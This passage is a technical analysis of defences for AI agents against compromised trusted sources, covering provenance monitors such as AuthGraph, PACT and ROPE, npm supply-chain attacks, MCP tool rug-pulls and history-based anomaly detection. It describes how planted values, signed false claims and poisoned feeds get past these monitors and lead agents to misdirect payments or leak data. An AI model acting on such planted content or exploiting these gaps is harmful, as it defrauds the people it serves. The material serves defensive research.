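The labelling assumption fails in the theft of the supplier's payment. Suppose the agent queries the captured feed with a supplier number from the company's own purchase records, so the inputs are trusted. The feed is on the list of authoritative tools and its signature is valid. The monitor therefore labels the record "trusted tool" and gives it the class "act".

At step 1, *v* is the attacker's account number. At step 2, the monitor finds no untrusted item that supports it, so *U* is empty. At step 3, the monitor allows the payment, so it never reaches step 4, where checks with the registry and the bank could have flagged the account number.

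Louck writes that requiring two independent parties "bounds the damage of any single compromised channel". This is true when the compromised party is one of those confirming an untrusted value, because it contributes only one of the two votes the monitor requires. Louck's tests of a compromised confirmer support this. But the two-party rule gives no protection in the supplier's case, because the supplier's feed provides the value itself and the algorithm allows the payment before counting any votes. Louck's list of limitations is consistent with this reading, as it includes the fact that values from a trusted tool take effect without a prompt.

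If the agent had taken the supplier number from an emailed invoice, the rule for tool calls would have marked the feed's reply as untrusted, and the monitor would have required two confirmations. That would probably have stopped the theft, but the agent would need the same confirmations for every legitimate payment. An operator could deliberately get a similar effect by skipping step 3 whenever a payee's details change.

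### The same limit in AuthGraph, PACT and ROPE

Three other monitors enforce origin in different ways, and each depends on the honesty of some source.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, a system that compares what the agent did with a plan that no outside text could have influenced. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and states which tool may supply each sensitive value. For example, a flight code must come from the flight search. If a hotel listing plants a false code and the agent tries to book it, the checker doesn't find the code in the flight results and blocks the booking. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, this reduced attack success with GPT-4o from 40% to 1%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. But the first limitation the paper lists is a poisoned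 authoritative source. If an attacker alters the flight search's own database, the false code comes from the expected tool and passes the check. The supplier's feed would pass for the same reason. When a trusted source is hijacked, the agent can still call the same tools in the same order and take each value from the same kind of source as in an honest run, so a checker that looks only at those features can't detect the attack.

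*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that gives each argument of a tool call a role. A web page may supply the body of an email, which has the role "content", but not the recipient, which has the role "target". A value built from several sources keeps all their origins and takes the lowest trust level among them, so passing it through another tool doesn't raise its trust level. With the three strongest of five models on AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. By default, PACT gives external services the lowest trust level, so it would refuse to take a payee from the supplier's feed. To pay suppliers this way, the company would have to raise the feed's trust level or add a trusted procedure that certifies the account number. If that procedure only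 verified the feed's signature, it would also certify the attacker's number. Fan and colleagues say that labelling a tool's output as too trusted is the one labelling error their other safeguards don't mitigate.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) sets separate rules for each task. A model given only trusted input, mainly the user's request, selects where each sensitive value may come from, such as the request itself, an authenticated source that the user named, or protected fields in the user's own records. A fixed program then accepts a value only if it appears in full in an allowed source. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time across four models. The guarantee assumes that the source named in the platform's identity stamp really wrote the stamped content. The thief's record carries the supplier's stamp, so ROPE accepts the thief's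 account number if the user named the supplier's feed as the source of the bank details.

ROPE's failures on honest tasks show why operators are likely to trust more sources over time. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill using the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appears only in the body of the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written, so it blocks the payment. Of the 96 failed honest tasks in which ROPE blocked a call, 83 failed for this kind of reason. Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures could make more sources acceptable. A signed bill would let the agent complete the payment, but anyone who took control of the electricity company's signing system could then choose the payee.

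### A valid signature on a false claim

Some of the attacks that these monitors allow don't require hijacking a source. In the experiment by Louck and colleagues on false package descriptions, the publisher used its own account to make false claims about a competitor. The experiment tested 24 pairs of packages across four registries, each with the other evidence favouring the honest package by three different margins, for a total of 72 cases. The false claim succeeded in all 72 without a defence and in 69 with a valid signature, which the model often cited as a reason to believe the claim. The difference of three cases is too small to show that the signature helped.

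The result of 72 out of 72 comes from a set-up that was susceptible to the attack. When Louck and colleagues tried the attack on 13 other models, its success ranged from none of 24 cases on GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 on Mistral Nemo. They did not repeat the signature test across those models, so it is unknown how often other models would misread a signature.

Telling the model who published each description did not stop the attack either. Louck and colleagues rewrote each one as a quotation attributed to its publisher, and the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as if the claim were true. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. An agent's designers therefore can't rely on the model to draw the right conclusion from an accurate origin label.

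Enforcing origin outside the model doesn't help in this case, because the origin is correct. Louck and colleagues ran CaMeL with a policy that trusts a package name when it comes from the package's own publisher. That policy stopped none of 131 successful attacks. A strict policy stopped all 131 but also refused all 348 legitimate choices, because every package name has to come from the registry.

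Their own remedy is to check standing, or whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not announce that a competitor's has been abandoned. Removing sentences that fail this check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks and changed none of the honest choices. The check would not stop the theft from the supplier, because the captured feed carries a claim about the supplier's own bank account, which the supplier is entitled to make claims about.

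## When the attested origin is itself hijacked

The thief's record from the supplier's feed passes both signature and origin checks, because everything those checks examine is correct. Several attacks on npm packages in 2026 show that demanding more detailed attestations from its sources would do little to help the company, because the hijacked releases came with valid, signed build records.

### Why an honest record and a captured one can match

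An attestation records what the signing platform observed. The recipient applies a rule *f* to the record and gets a decision:

decision = f(record)

If an attacker slips malicious code into a release that uses the project's real repository, workflow and builder, every field the recipient can check will match its expected value. The rule must therefore return the same decision as it would for an honest release. In the formula for the odds of capture, P(pass | captured) equals P(pass | honest), so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

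The malicious file's attestation will contain a new digest and may list the attacker's commit. But every honest release also has a new digest and usually a new commit, so the recipient doesn't know in advance what these values should be.

The argument needs three assumptions:

1. The record contains only what the platform can observe.
2. The attacker can change the release without changing any field that the recipient can judge.
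3. The recipient decides from the record alone.

A defence has to make at least one of these conditions false. An isolated build platform can ensure that an attacker can alter a package only by changing its source code or build settings, which the record identifies. A record that also covers code review gives the recipient more to check. A recipient who rebuilds the package or monitors the publisher no longer relies on the record alone. Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker controls, which differed between the npm cases.

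### TanStack: a captured build job

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes. According to the project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the releases went through the legitimate trusted-publishing link between npm and TanStack's repository, and the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow.

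The attacker didn't need a maintainer's password or npm token. In TanStack's account of the incident, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, Tanner Linsley traces the attack to a workflow that measured how proposed changes would affect package size. To do this, it built code from pull requests, changes that anyone may propose and the maintainers haven't yet accepted. The workflow's author had tried to contain the risk by giving the build job read-only permissions, but those permissions don't govern the cache of downloaded dependencies, which the job shared with the release workflow.

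The attacker's pull request planted altered files in the cache. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated, harmless changes, and each merge started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, whose code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

SLSA reports that the resulting attestations listed a GitHub-hosted machine, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch. All of this was correct, so a policy requiring the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the packages. The malicious code had entered through the cache and was not in the repository's source code, although a reader of the attestations would naturally infer that the files came from that source.

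TanStack had no alerts on its own publications, and outsiders noticed the attack first. According to Linsley's timeline, a researcher posted a full analysis in TanStack's issue tracker at about 19:50 UTC, 24 to 29 minutes after the releases, although Linsley's summary gives the delay as 20 minutes. Linsley also credits the discovery to two different people, the author of that post and a researcher at StepSecurity, the company that flagged the Cline release.

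The exposure continued after the maintainers found out. At about 21:00 they began marking the versions as deprecated, which warns users but leaves the files in place. npm doesn't let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security team to remove nearly all of them. Linsley writes that this added hours, but he gives no end time. He also thinks the team was lucky that the attacker's code broke the project's tests, which made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

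The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole credentials from machines that installed it and republished other packages maintained by the machines' owners. SLSA reports that it spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports that the attack reached it the same day. Mandiant, a security firm, began investigating Grafana's systems on June 1 and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

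### The dispute over TanStack's SLSA level

Several reports described the malicious TanStack packages as having valid attestations at SLSA Build level 3, the highest level. If that were right, the attack would be evidence that isolating builds doesn't work.

SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The attack violated all the isolation conditions that level 3 adds, and SLSA concludes that a platform that met them would have blocked this route.

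SLSA is defending its own specification, but the evidence supports it. Linsley's account describes the shared cache and the token in memory, and the written requirements for level 3 exclude both. The reports probably treated a valid signature as proof of the level. The signature doesn't show how well a platform isolates its builds, so the recipient has to check that separately.

The SLSA project also concedes that level 3 would not have fixed the original mistake. Its specification doesn't cover whether a workflow is safe to run on outsiders' code, and an attacker who exploits an unsafe workflow can steal publishing credentials instead of poisoning a cache.

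A similar attack hit AsyncAPI, an open-source project, in July. Microsoft (2026) found that a workflow with the same kind of misconfiguration had exposed the access token of a bot account. The attacker used the token to push malicious code to branches that publish automatically. The project's legitimate workflow then built the code and signed accurate provenance for it. Isolating builds from each other would not have prevented this last step, because the malicious code was already in the source.

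### keyv: a captured maintainer account

keyv is a caching library that many JavaScript tools depend on. npm recorded about 620 million downloads of it in the 30 days before August 4, 2026, when someone added malicious code to its repository and released the result as version 6.0.0. Installing the package was enough to run the code.

Wiz (2026), a cloud security company, attributes the attack to a maintainer's compromised GitHub account. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the evidence fits a stolen account, credential or session, or some other break in the release path. In any of these cases the attacker could change the source code, which the TanStack attacker never did.

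The attestation for version 6.0.0 correctly identified GitHub Actions as the publisher. Snyk found that the malicious code was in the tagged source, so the project's normal workflow had built what the repository contained. A perfectly isolated build platform would have produced the same package with an equally valid attestation, and a rebuild from that source would have reproduced the malware.

The attacker also added settings files that could run malware when a developer or coding agent opened the project and trusted its configuration. GitHub displayed a "verified" badge on that commit. Snyk points out that the badge proves GitHub signed the commit, but not that the maintainer authorized the change. An agent that trusted the project's settings because of the badge would make the same mistake as one that treats a publisher's signature as proof that the publisher's claims are true.

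Version 6.0.0 appeared at 09:35 UTC. Between 09:49 and 09:51, three reports of the attack appeared in the project's issue tracker. They later became unavailable, and Snyk doesn't establish who removed them. Someone with control of a maintainer's account may be able to delete such reports, so the absence of complaints on a project's page is weak evidence that a release is safe.

After the reports, the attacker continued to publish malicious versions, releasing them for several related packages from 10:09 onwards. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen posted public warnings at 10:18 and 10:20. By 11:16, npm had removed three of the 11 malicious releases Snyk identified. The other eight, including keyv 6.0.0, were still the versions npm offered by default. By then, keyv's malicious version had been available for at least 101 minutes, most of them after the first report.

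The worm then spread to other maintainers' packages. Endor Labs, a software security company, verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports more than 1,300 versions. Endor Labs found that the later releases typically relied on stolen npm tokens and had no provenance.

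A company that refused packages without provenance would have accepted keyv 6.0.0 but rejected most of the releases that followed, which is a fair illustration of how much protection attestation offers.

### dforge-mcp: a captured tool server

For 105 minutes on September 9, 2026, an attacker used the maintainer's account for @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an MCP server package. Infosecurity Magazine describes the attack, drawing on a September 20 report by the security company CloudSEK.

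The attacker could already push changes to the project's main branch. CloudSEK couldn't establish how, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine. The attacker edited the release workflow to run on any change to the main branch, and 14 minutes later edited it again so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious release, version 0.2.20, failed and broke installation. Version 0.2.21 worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

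Sigstore's public log still contains the attestation for 0.2.21, which correctly names the attacker's commit. The package would also pass npm's command for checking signatures and attestations. The stolen credentials permitted every step, and CloudSEK found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in any of the software involved.

The malicious code ran when the MCP server started, not during installation. Disabling install scripts, a common precaution against npm malware, would not have stopped it. The code eventually gave the attacker a remote shell, which let them run commands on the machine from elsewhere. A tool server often runs on a machine where the agent also has access to files and credentials, so the attacker wouldn't need to deceive the model to reach them.

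It isn't clear who noticed the release or withdrew it. When CloudSEK published its report 11 days later, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning. The malicious version was no longer the default, but some projects might have kept installing it because they use a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of each package. CloudSEK recommends treating any lockfile that lists 0.2.21 as evidence of possible compromise. It found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organization.

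### The naming flaw: a captured repository name

In October 2026, Bloom Security published a flaw that would have let an attacker who needed only a maintainer's abandoned repository name take over packages. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month.

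When a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm stores the name of the repository that is allowed to publish. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number that survives renaming and transfers, and includes it in the identity token, but npm didn't check it. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could create one under the old name, just as someone can register a lapsed web domain. They could then add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package.

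The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm ignored the number only until the first successful release from the repository. The exposed packages were those whose maintainers had authorized a repository, never published from it, and then given up its name. GitHub also permanently retires some popular names when their owners rename or delete their accounts, so Bloom counted only names that an attacker could claim.

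Bloom tested the attack on its own package and repositories. The release came with a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. This would expose the attack to a recipient who expected the project's new repository name, but one who still expected the old name would see an exact match, even though the repository behind it had changed. Distinguishing the attacker's repository from the original requires the permanent number or other evidence of who controls the repository.

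Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, GitHub validated it three days later, and the fix followed on October 2. How long each package was exposed depends on when its old name became available. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

Under the new rule, a trusted-publishing arrangement expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes successfully in that time. The first release then ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent ID number. Help Net Security notes that it is unclear from GitHub's statement whether the rule applies to arrangements used to publish before the change. The Hacker News' account implies that npm was already checking the ID number for those. According to Bloom, npm's trusted publishing for GitLab, another code host, has the same weakness.

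Bloom argues that coding agents increase the risk. It estimates, from its own data on dozens of organizations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, excluding dependencies. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer first. Software would therefore have to enforce a rule about which repository may publish each package, since a person is unlikely to inspect hundreds of attestations a month.

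### What isolation, recorded review and permanent numbers would have stopped

SLSA's response to the TanStack attack separates the evidence in an attestation from the policy a recipient applies to it. Isolating builds from one another makes the evidence more reliable, because an attacker who wants to change the package then has to change its source code or its declared settings, and the attestation identifies both. The release may still be malicious, but the recipient can check the identified source and settings for the attacker's change.

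SLSA version 1.2 includes a Source Track, a set of requirements for recording how each change entered a repository. A source attestation can show whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the project's review rules, and which identities took part. If a recipient requires one alongside the build attestation, an attacker who controls the repository has to satisfy the review requirements as well as get the code built.

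In the keyv attack, for example, the known evidence points to one hijacked account. If the project had required a second maintainer to approve each change, and recipients had demanded proof of that approval, the attacker would have needed a second account or a maintainer willing to approve the malware. Otherwise, the source record would have lacked the approval, and recipients could have rejected the release.

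Permanent repository numbers come from GitHub's fix for the naming flaw, not from SLSA's reply. The table compares the three measures based on the published accounts of each case.

| Case | Isolated builds | Required approval by a second person | Permanent repository number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Blocks the route through the cache | No effect, because the malicious code was not in the source | No effect, because it was the real repository |
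| keyv | No effect, because the malicious code was in the source | Blocks an attacker with only one account | No effect, because it was the real repository |
| dforge-mcp | No effect, because the malicious code was in the source | Blocks an attacker with only one account | No effect, because it was the real repository |
| Naming flaw | No effect, because the attacker runs an ordinary build | Little effect, because the attacker can appoint reviewers in the new repository | Blocks the takeover |

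Each measure also needs someone to check the result. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) examines a June attack on more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. The attacker published from a throwaway branch instead of the protected main branch. npm accepted the releases because it tied trust to the name of the workflow file, whichever branch the file was on. The attestations correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody checked which branch they listed.

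The record from the Red Hat attack was therefore distinguishable from that of a legitimate release. A recipient who required releases to come from the main branch could have rejected the packages using the attestation alone. The TanStack packages would have passed that check, because the compromised job was running on the main branch.

npm has also closed some ways of starting a release. The Hacker News reports that it now rejects trusted-publishing tokens from workflows that a comment on an issue triggers, in addition to an earlier restriction on a trigger for pull requests. These rules make it harder for outsiders to reach a publishing token directly. They probably wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, where the token belonged to a release job that a maintainer's merge had started.

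SLSA's reply also suggests looking beyond the record. Both TanStack release jobs failed, yet packages came out of them, and an alert on that combination could have caught the attack within minutes. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, which could have exposed the difference between TanStack's clean source and its malicious packages. Both methods are consistent with the argument about records, because they give the recipient information that the attestation didn't contain.

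### Captures that satisfy every rule

Even with isolated builds, recorded reviews and permanent repository numbers, an attacker can succeed by controlling everyone whose approval the rules require. The difficulty depends heavily on how many people must approve. Linsley notes that seven people maintained TanStack's npm packages, so an attacker had seven sets of credentials to target.

Suppose each of seven maintainers has a 1% chance of losing an account in a given year, independently of the others. If any one account can publish, the chance that an attacker gains control is

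1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%.

If publishing requires two accounts, an attacker must capture at least two of the seven, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁷ − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.2%.

The 1% figure is illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic. One convincing phishing message might fool several maintainers, and malware on a shared server might steal all their credentials at once. An administrator who can add reviewers or turn off the review rule may be able to bypass it with a single account, unless recipients check that the rule stayed in force. A project with only one maintainer has nobody else to approve its changes.

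Attackers can also deceive account holders without taking over their accounts. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) raised this problem after the compromise of Axios, another widely used npm package. A source attestation could show that an authorized reviewer approved a change, but not whether the reviewer read it carefully or understood it. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* draws a similar lesson from keyv, arguing that a signing system is only as trustworthy as whoever can trigger it.

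Protecting accounts makes these takeovers rarer. According to GitHub, in June 2026 npm began placing high-impact accounts in read-only mode for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The delay gives the real owner time to regain control. But it protects npm accounts, and the keyv and dforge-mcp releases went through GitHub workflows. A thief who steals an active session may also not need to take either of the actions that trigger the delay.

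If the owner is the attacker, as in a rug pull, stronger account security doesn't help. The owner can write the code, follow the review rules with a willing colleague, and publish from the correct repository on an isolated platform, and every statement in the attestations would still be true.

A legitimate project can also include a hijacked dependency. The project's own source and reviews may be in order, and its attestation may even list the malicious version it used. According to SLSA, good provenance for a package doesn't establish that its dependencies are safe. A recipient would have to check the dependencies' records too, but even a malicious dependency like keyv 6.0.0 would have a valid record.

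The Kettle and AEX papers acknowledge similar limits. Kettle's dependency check would probably have rejected TanStack's altered cache files, but keyv's malware is the kind of backdoor that Arko and Asad admit it can't catch. If an attacker controlled the service that signs responses under AEX, the agent would receive false answers with valid signatures.

The measures that would have helped on npm only partly apply to the supplier's feed. The feed has no build to isolate, and a permanent identifier would match because the thief published from the supplier's real portal. The equivalent of recorded review would be requiring a second employee to sign each change of bank details, which would stop a thief who had stolen only one session. But if the thief also stole the second employee's key or tricked that employee into signing, the agent would receive a false account number with two valid signatures.

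## Watching a trusted source for unusual changes

The thief's record has two valid signatures, but it contains an account number that the supplier's feed has never published before. The company can notice this only if it keeps its own history of the feed and compares each new record with that history.

### Building and using a baseline

Monitoring a source takes four steps:

1. Choose what to record. The most useful fields rarely change at an honest source, and an attacker has to change them to gain anything. A supplier's account number meets both conditions. An invoice total is less useful, because it differs from one honest invoice to the next.
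2. Build a baseline from the source's past items, and store it where neither the source nor the agent can edit it.
3. Compare each new item with the baseline before the agent uses it.
4. Hold any item that differs, and send it to a person or a stricter check for a decision. Add it to the baseline only after someone accepts it.

The last condition stops an attacker from making a false value look normal by publishing it repeatedly.

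Small mistakes in the comparison cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a scanner that judges the descriptions in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and stores a hash of each one. A later comparison with the registry found 781 descriptions that seemed to have changed, but 34 were the same, because the scanner had stripped surrounding spaces before hashing and the comparison had not.

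### Changes in how a source publishes

The first kind of signal comes from the release process. A company could apply this rule to each new version of a package:

hold the release if its build run failed, **or** its release trigger has changed since the last accepted version, **or** earlier versions had provenance and this one has none.

The first condition fits the TanStack attack. SLSA explains that the workflow's own test step caught a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. Standard tools for checking SLSA provenance don't look up whether a run succeeded, so a monitor has to wait for the run to finish and then query the build service for the result.

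SLSA estimates that such an alert could have cut the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic for npm as a whole, since outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour anyway. A company that held the releases back from its own agents would have benefited fully.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that after the dforge-mcp attack, CloudSEK recommended an alert on edits to a release trigger, which would have given 14 minutes' warning. The alert should go somewhere it can't be silenced from the maintainer's account, because the intruder controlled that account. Honest maintainers also edit their workflows, so an alert is a reason to review the change, not proof of an attack.

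The third condition could have caught the malicious Cline release and many of the later ones in the keyv attack, but only if earlier releases of the affected packages had attestations.

### Changes in a tool's definition

Bhatt and colleagues explain that a rug pull can go unnoticed because, after approval, MCP clients typically don't fetch and verify the complete definition again before each call.

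Rug-pull scanners fill this gap by pinning the hash of each approved tool, much as ETDI does. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, a survey of MCP defences, list MCP-Scan as a scanner that pins tools and also searches their descriptions for planted instructions. Cisco's scanner combines fixed text patterns with a language model's judgement. A sound rule for this second kind of signal is:

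hold the tool if the hash of its complete definition changes, and show the reviewer any new parameters or instructions first.

The hash has to cover the complete definition because the model reads all of it. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in parameter titles, default values and fields that the original tool never had.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) shows that software that checks less of a tool's definition can miss a change to it. Its test server changed a file-reading tool in the middle of a session. The new version removed a restriction confining the tool to a sandbox and added a parameter for a web address, but kept the same name and description. Version 0.4.2 of MCP-Scan gave no warning because it hashed only the description. The official MCP developer kit for TypeScript sent the broadened call without comparing the two definitions. According to its source code, the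 VS Code editor keeps a tool's approval after such a change because it identifies the tool by name. These results describe the software as of September 30, 2026.

Complete pinning would have required 2,004 new approvals from users across the existing tools that *SchemaCaps* examined, 807 of them for changes to a description or title alone. Pinning only the input format would have required 1,197. *SchemaCaps* proposes reducing these requests by asking again only when an update widens what a tool accepts. This check would miss a harmful change in behaviour that a server combines with a harmless-looking edit to the description, as well as an instruction planted in the description. For a tool that can move money or read private files, complete pinning seems worth the extra approvals.

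Hashing a tool's definition does not reveal changes in the code behind it. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour by sending it the same calls repeatedly and comparing the answers. Over 77 days, ten tools appeared to change, but three of those changes came from the measurement set-up, leaving seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. In one of the three cases, a tool that lists the directories it may access gave a different answer because the researchers' own machine had changed.

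When *ProbeID* used such probes to decide which tools an agent could call, corrupted calls in its simulated attacks fell from 93 to 20. The check refused no calls in the runs without an attack, but those runs contained no legitimate updates, so they don't show how often the check would reject one.

### How often honest servers change

A defender who wants to pin tools needs to know how many harmless changes to expect, but the registry can't show this because it doesn't store tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one registered version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses. Of the 8,900, 370 (4.2%) kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but there is no way to distinguish a migration from a takeover, either in the registry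 or from a client.

Bharti followed the registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers changed their description and 11.9% changed some part of their entry. About three-quarters of servers never changed. The most active 5% produced 61% of the changes, and new servers changed most often.

Despite this uneven pattern, comparing a hash for every server is a better use of effort than watching only the servers that change frequently. The comparison takes almost no computation, and a reviewer has to read only the changes. Bharti tested the narrower policy by re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes. It caught only about 20% of the previously listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and it couldn't cover servers that had not yet joined the registry.

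*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring changes in tool definitions themselves, tracing 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and another 22.1% had disappeared. Edited descriptions and added tools were the most common changes in the published packages.

These figures show that a changed definition is ordinary, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues counted changes over each server's whole history, not per week, and did not separate honest changes from malicious ones. No one seems to have measured how often honest servers change their live tool definitions yet, so a company would have to record its own servers' changes for a few weeks before relying on the rule.

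### A new value after 41 consistent ones

The third kind of signal is a value that contradicts a long history. Kaplan (2026), in *We regret to inform you the agent did exactly what you asked*, gives an example from a fictional logistics company. An assistant answers employees' questions using the five most relevant items in a feed of internal notices. The approved carrier for expensive electronics is Stonepath, but an attacker adds notices naming SwiftCrate. Each false notice opens with the question an employee is likely to ask, which helps the search rank it highly. In a small demonstration, five such notices per fact changed the answers for all 50 targeted facts.

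Kaplan, who works for a company that sells agent monitoring, suggests comparing the new value with its history. In the illustration, a monitor has seen Stonepath 41 times and SwiftCrate once. The counts are invented, but the same comparison works for the supplier. Suppose the company has accepted 41 records from the feed, all with the same account number, and the 42nd has a new one. The rule could be:

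hold the record if the last 20 or more accepted records agree on the account number and the new one differs.

The length of the history affects how informative the change is. The 41 records contain 40 occasions on which the number could have changed, and it never did. A simple estimate of the chance that an honest supplier changes it next time is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imagined change and one imagined non-change to the record:

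P(change | honest) ≈ (0 + 1) ÷ (40 + 2) = 1/42 ≈ 2.4%.

A thief who wants the money will almost certainly change the number, so P(change | captured) is close to 1. Seeing the change therefore multiplies the odds that the source has been captured by about 42, whereas passing another signature check left them almost unchanged. With only five earlier records, the factor is 6. Whether a factor of 42 justifies stopping a payment depends on how rare captures are, which the alarm threshold should take into account.

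The estimate is rough, and a company with hundreds of suppliers could replace it with the rate at which those suppliers have changed banks. The 41 matching records all came from the same feed, so they don't count as 41 separate confirmations that the old number is right. Past payments that the supplier acknowledged receiving are better evidence, because they show that money sent to the old account arrived.

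### The email tests in ClawSafety

Agents sometimes compare a new value with other evidence without being told to. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 120 attacks on personal agents working in realistic workspaces of 50 to 60 files. In 40 of the attacks, the harmful content was an email that appeared to come from a trusted colleague.

The researchers had to redesign these emails several times. In one early version, the team's treasurer asked for a configuration update. The agent checked the values in the email against five local files, which all agreed with one another but not with the email, and flagged the message as a likely fraud. The researchers then planted the false values in a file and referred to it in the email. The agent rejected that file too, because the others contradicted it.

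The attack worked when the researchers planted a fraudulent bank routing number in five places: two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a reminder email. The notes made it look as if the team had discussed the change weeks earlier. Planting the number in all five places required far more access than sending one email. The attack also shows that comparing files is a weak check when an attacker can edit them. A baseline stored outside the workspace would still have held the old routing number.

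These episodes came from the design of the benchmark and don't count towards its scores. In the scored tests, email attacks succeeded in 45% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75% with GPT-5.1. The cases include leaked data and deleted files as well as changed payment details, so the rates don't measure how often an agent overlooks a contradictory value. Newer models may do better.

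The tests used spoofed senders rather than captured accounts, but another result suggests that a captured account would be at least as effective. In eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace files named the colleague who seemed to have sent the email. When the researchers replaced names with job titles, it leaked 19. Recognizing the sender apparently made the agent more trusting, and an attacker using the real account would benefit from that recognition. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the model to make the comparison unprompted.

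### Unusual effects on the agent

The fourth kind of signal appears in the agent's own behaviour. One simple measure is how many items each trusted source adds to the agent's memory. For example, a company could apply this rule:

hold further items from a source once it has written more in a day than on any of the previous 30 days.

A sudden burst matters because an attacker who has taken over a trusted tool could use it to add false corroboration to the agent's memory. The 30-day limit is only an example, and a company would have to allow for busy periods such as the end of a quarter. The rule wouldn't catch the supplier's thief, who needs to write only one record.

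A broader approach is to learn which sequences of actions are normal for an agent. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. Both actions are available to the agent, but the combination is unusual and may mean that an attacker is removing the evidence. Agent-Sentry records where each value in a tool call came from, then checks each proposed action in up to three layers:

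1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability *p* that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features, including the preceding actions and the share of values from untrusted sources. The system allows the action if *p* is below 0.33, blocks it if *p* is at least 0.66, and otherwise passes it on.
2. An allowlist holds the recipients, account numbers and similar values that appeared in earlier legitimate runs. The system allows a known value from a trusted source.
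3. If the case is still unclear, a language model judges whether the action matches the user's request.

Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version that replaces the trained classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written tests. One test warns when an action follows another that it has never followed in a legitimate run. The results depend heavily on whether the evaluation data resembles the data used to build the baseline.

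| Data used to build the baseline | Data used for testing | First layer | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | The remaining fifth | Trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Four-fifths of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | The remaining fifth | Hand-written tests | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| All of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Trained classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
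| All of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Hand-written tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| All runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Hand-written tests | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's abstract leads with the last row, where the system had already seen every run in the test. The third and fourth rows are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar work. In those rows, it still blocked most attacks, but it also stopped between a fifth and a third of legitimate runs, or slightly more. Users in AgentDojo and AgentDyn often ask an agent to take all the payment details from a file, whereas most requests in Agent-Sentry's own benchmark include at least one of those details. The system treated this unfamiliar but legitimate pattern as suspicious.

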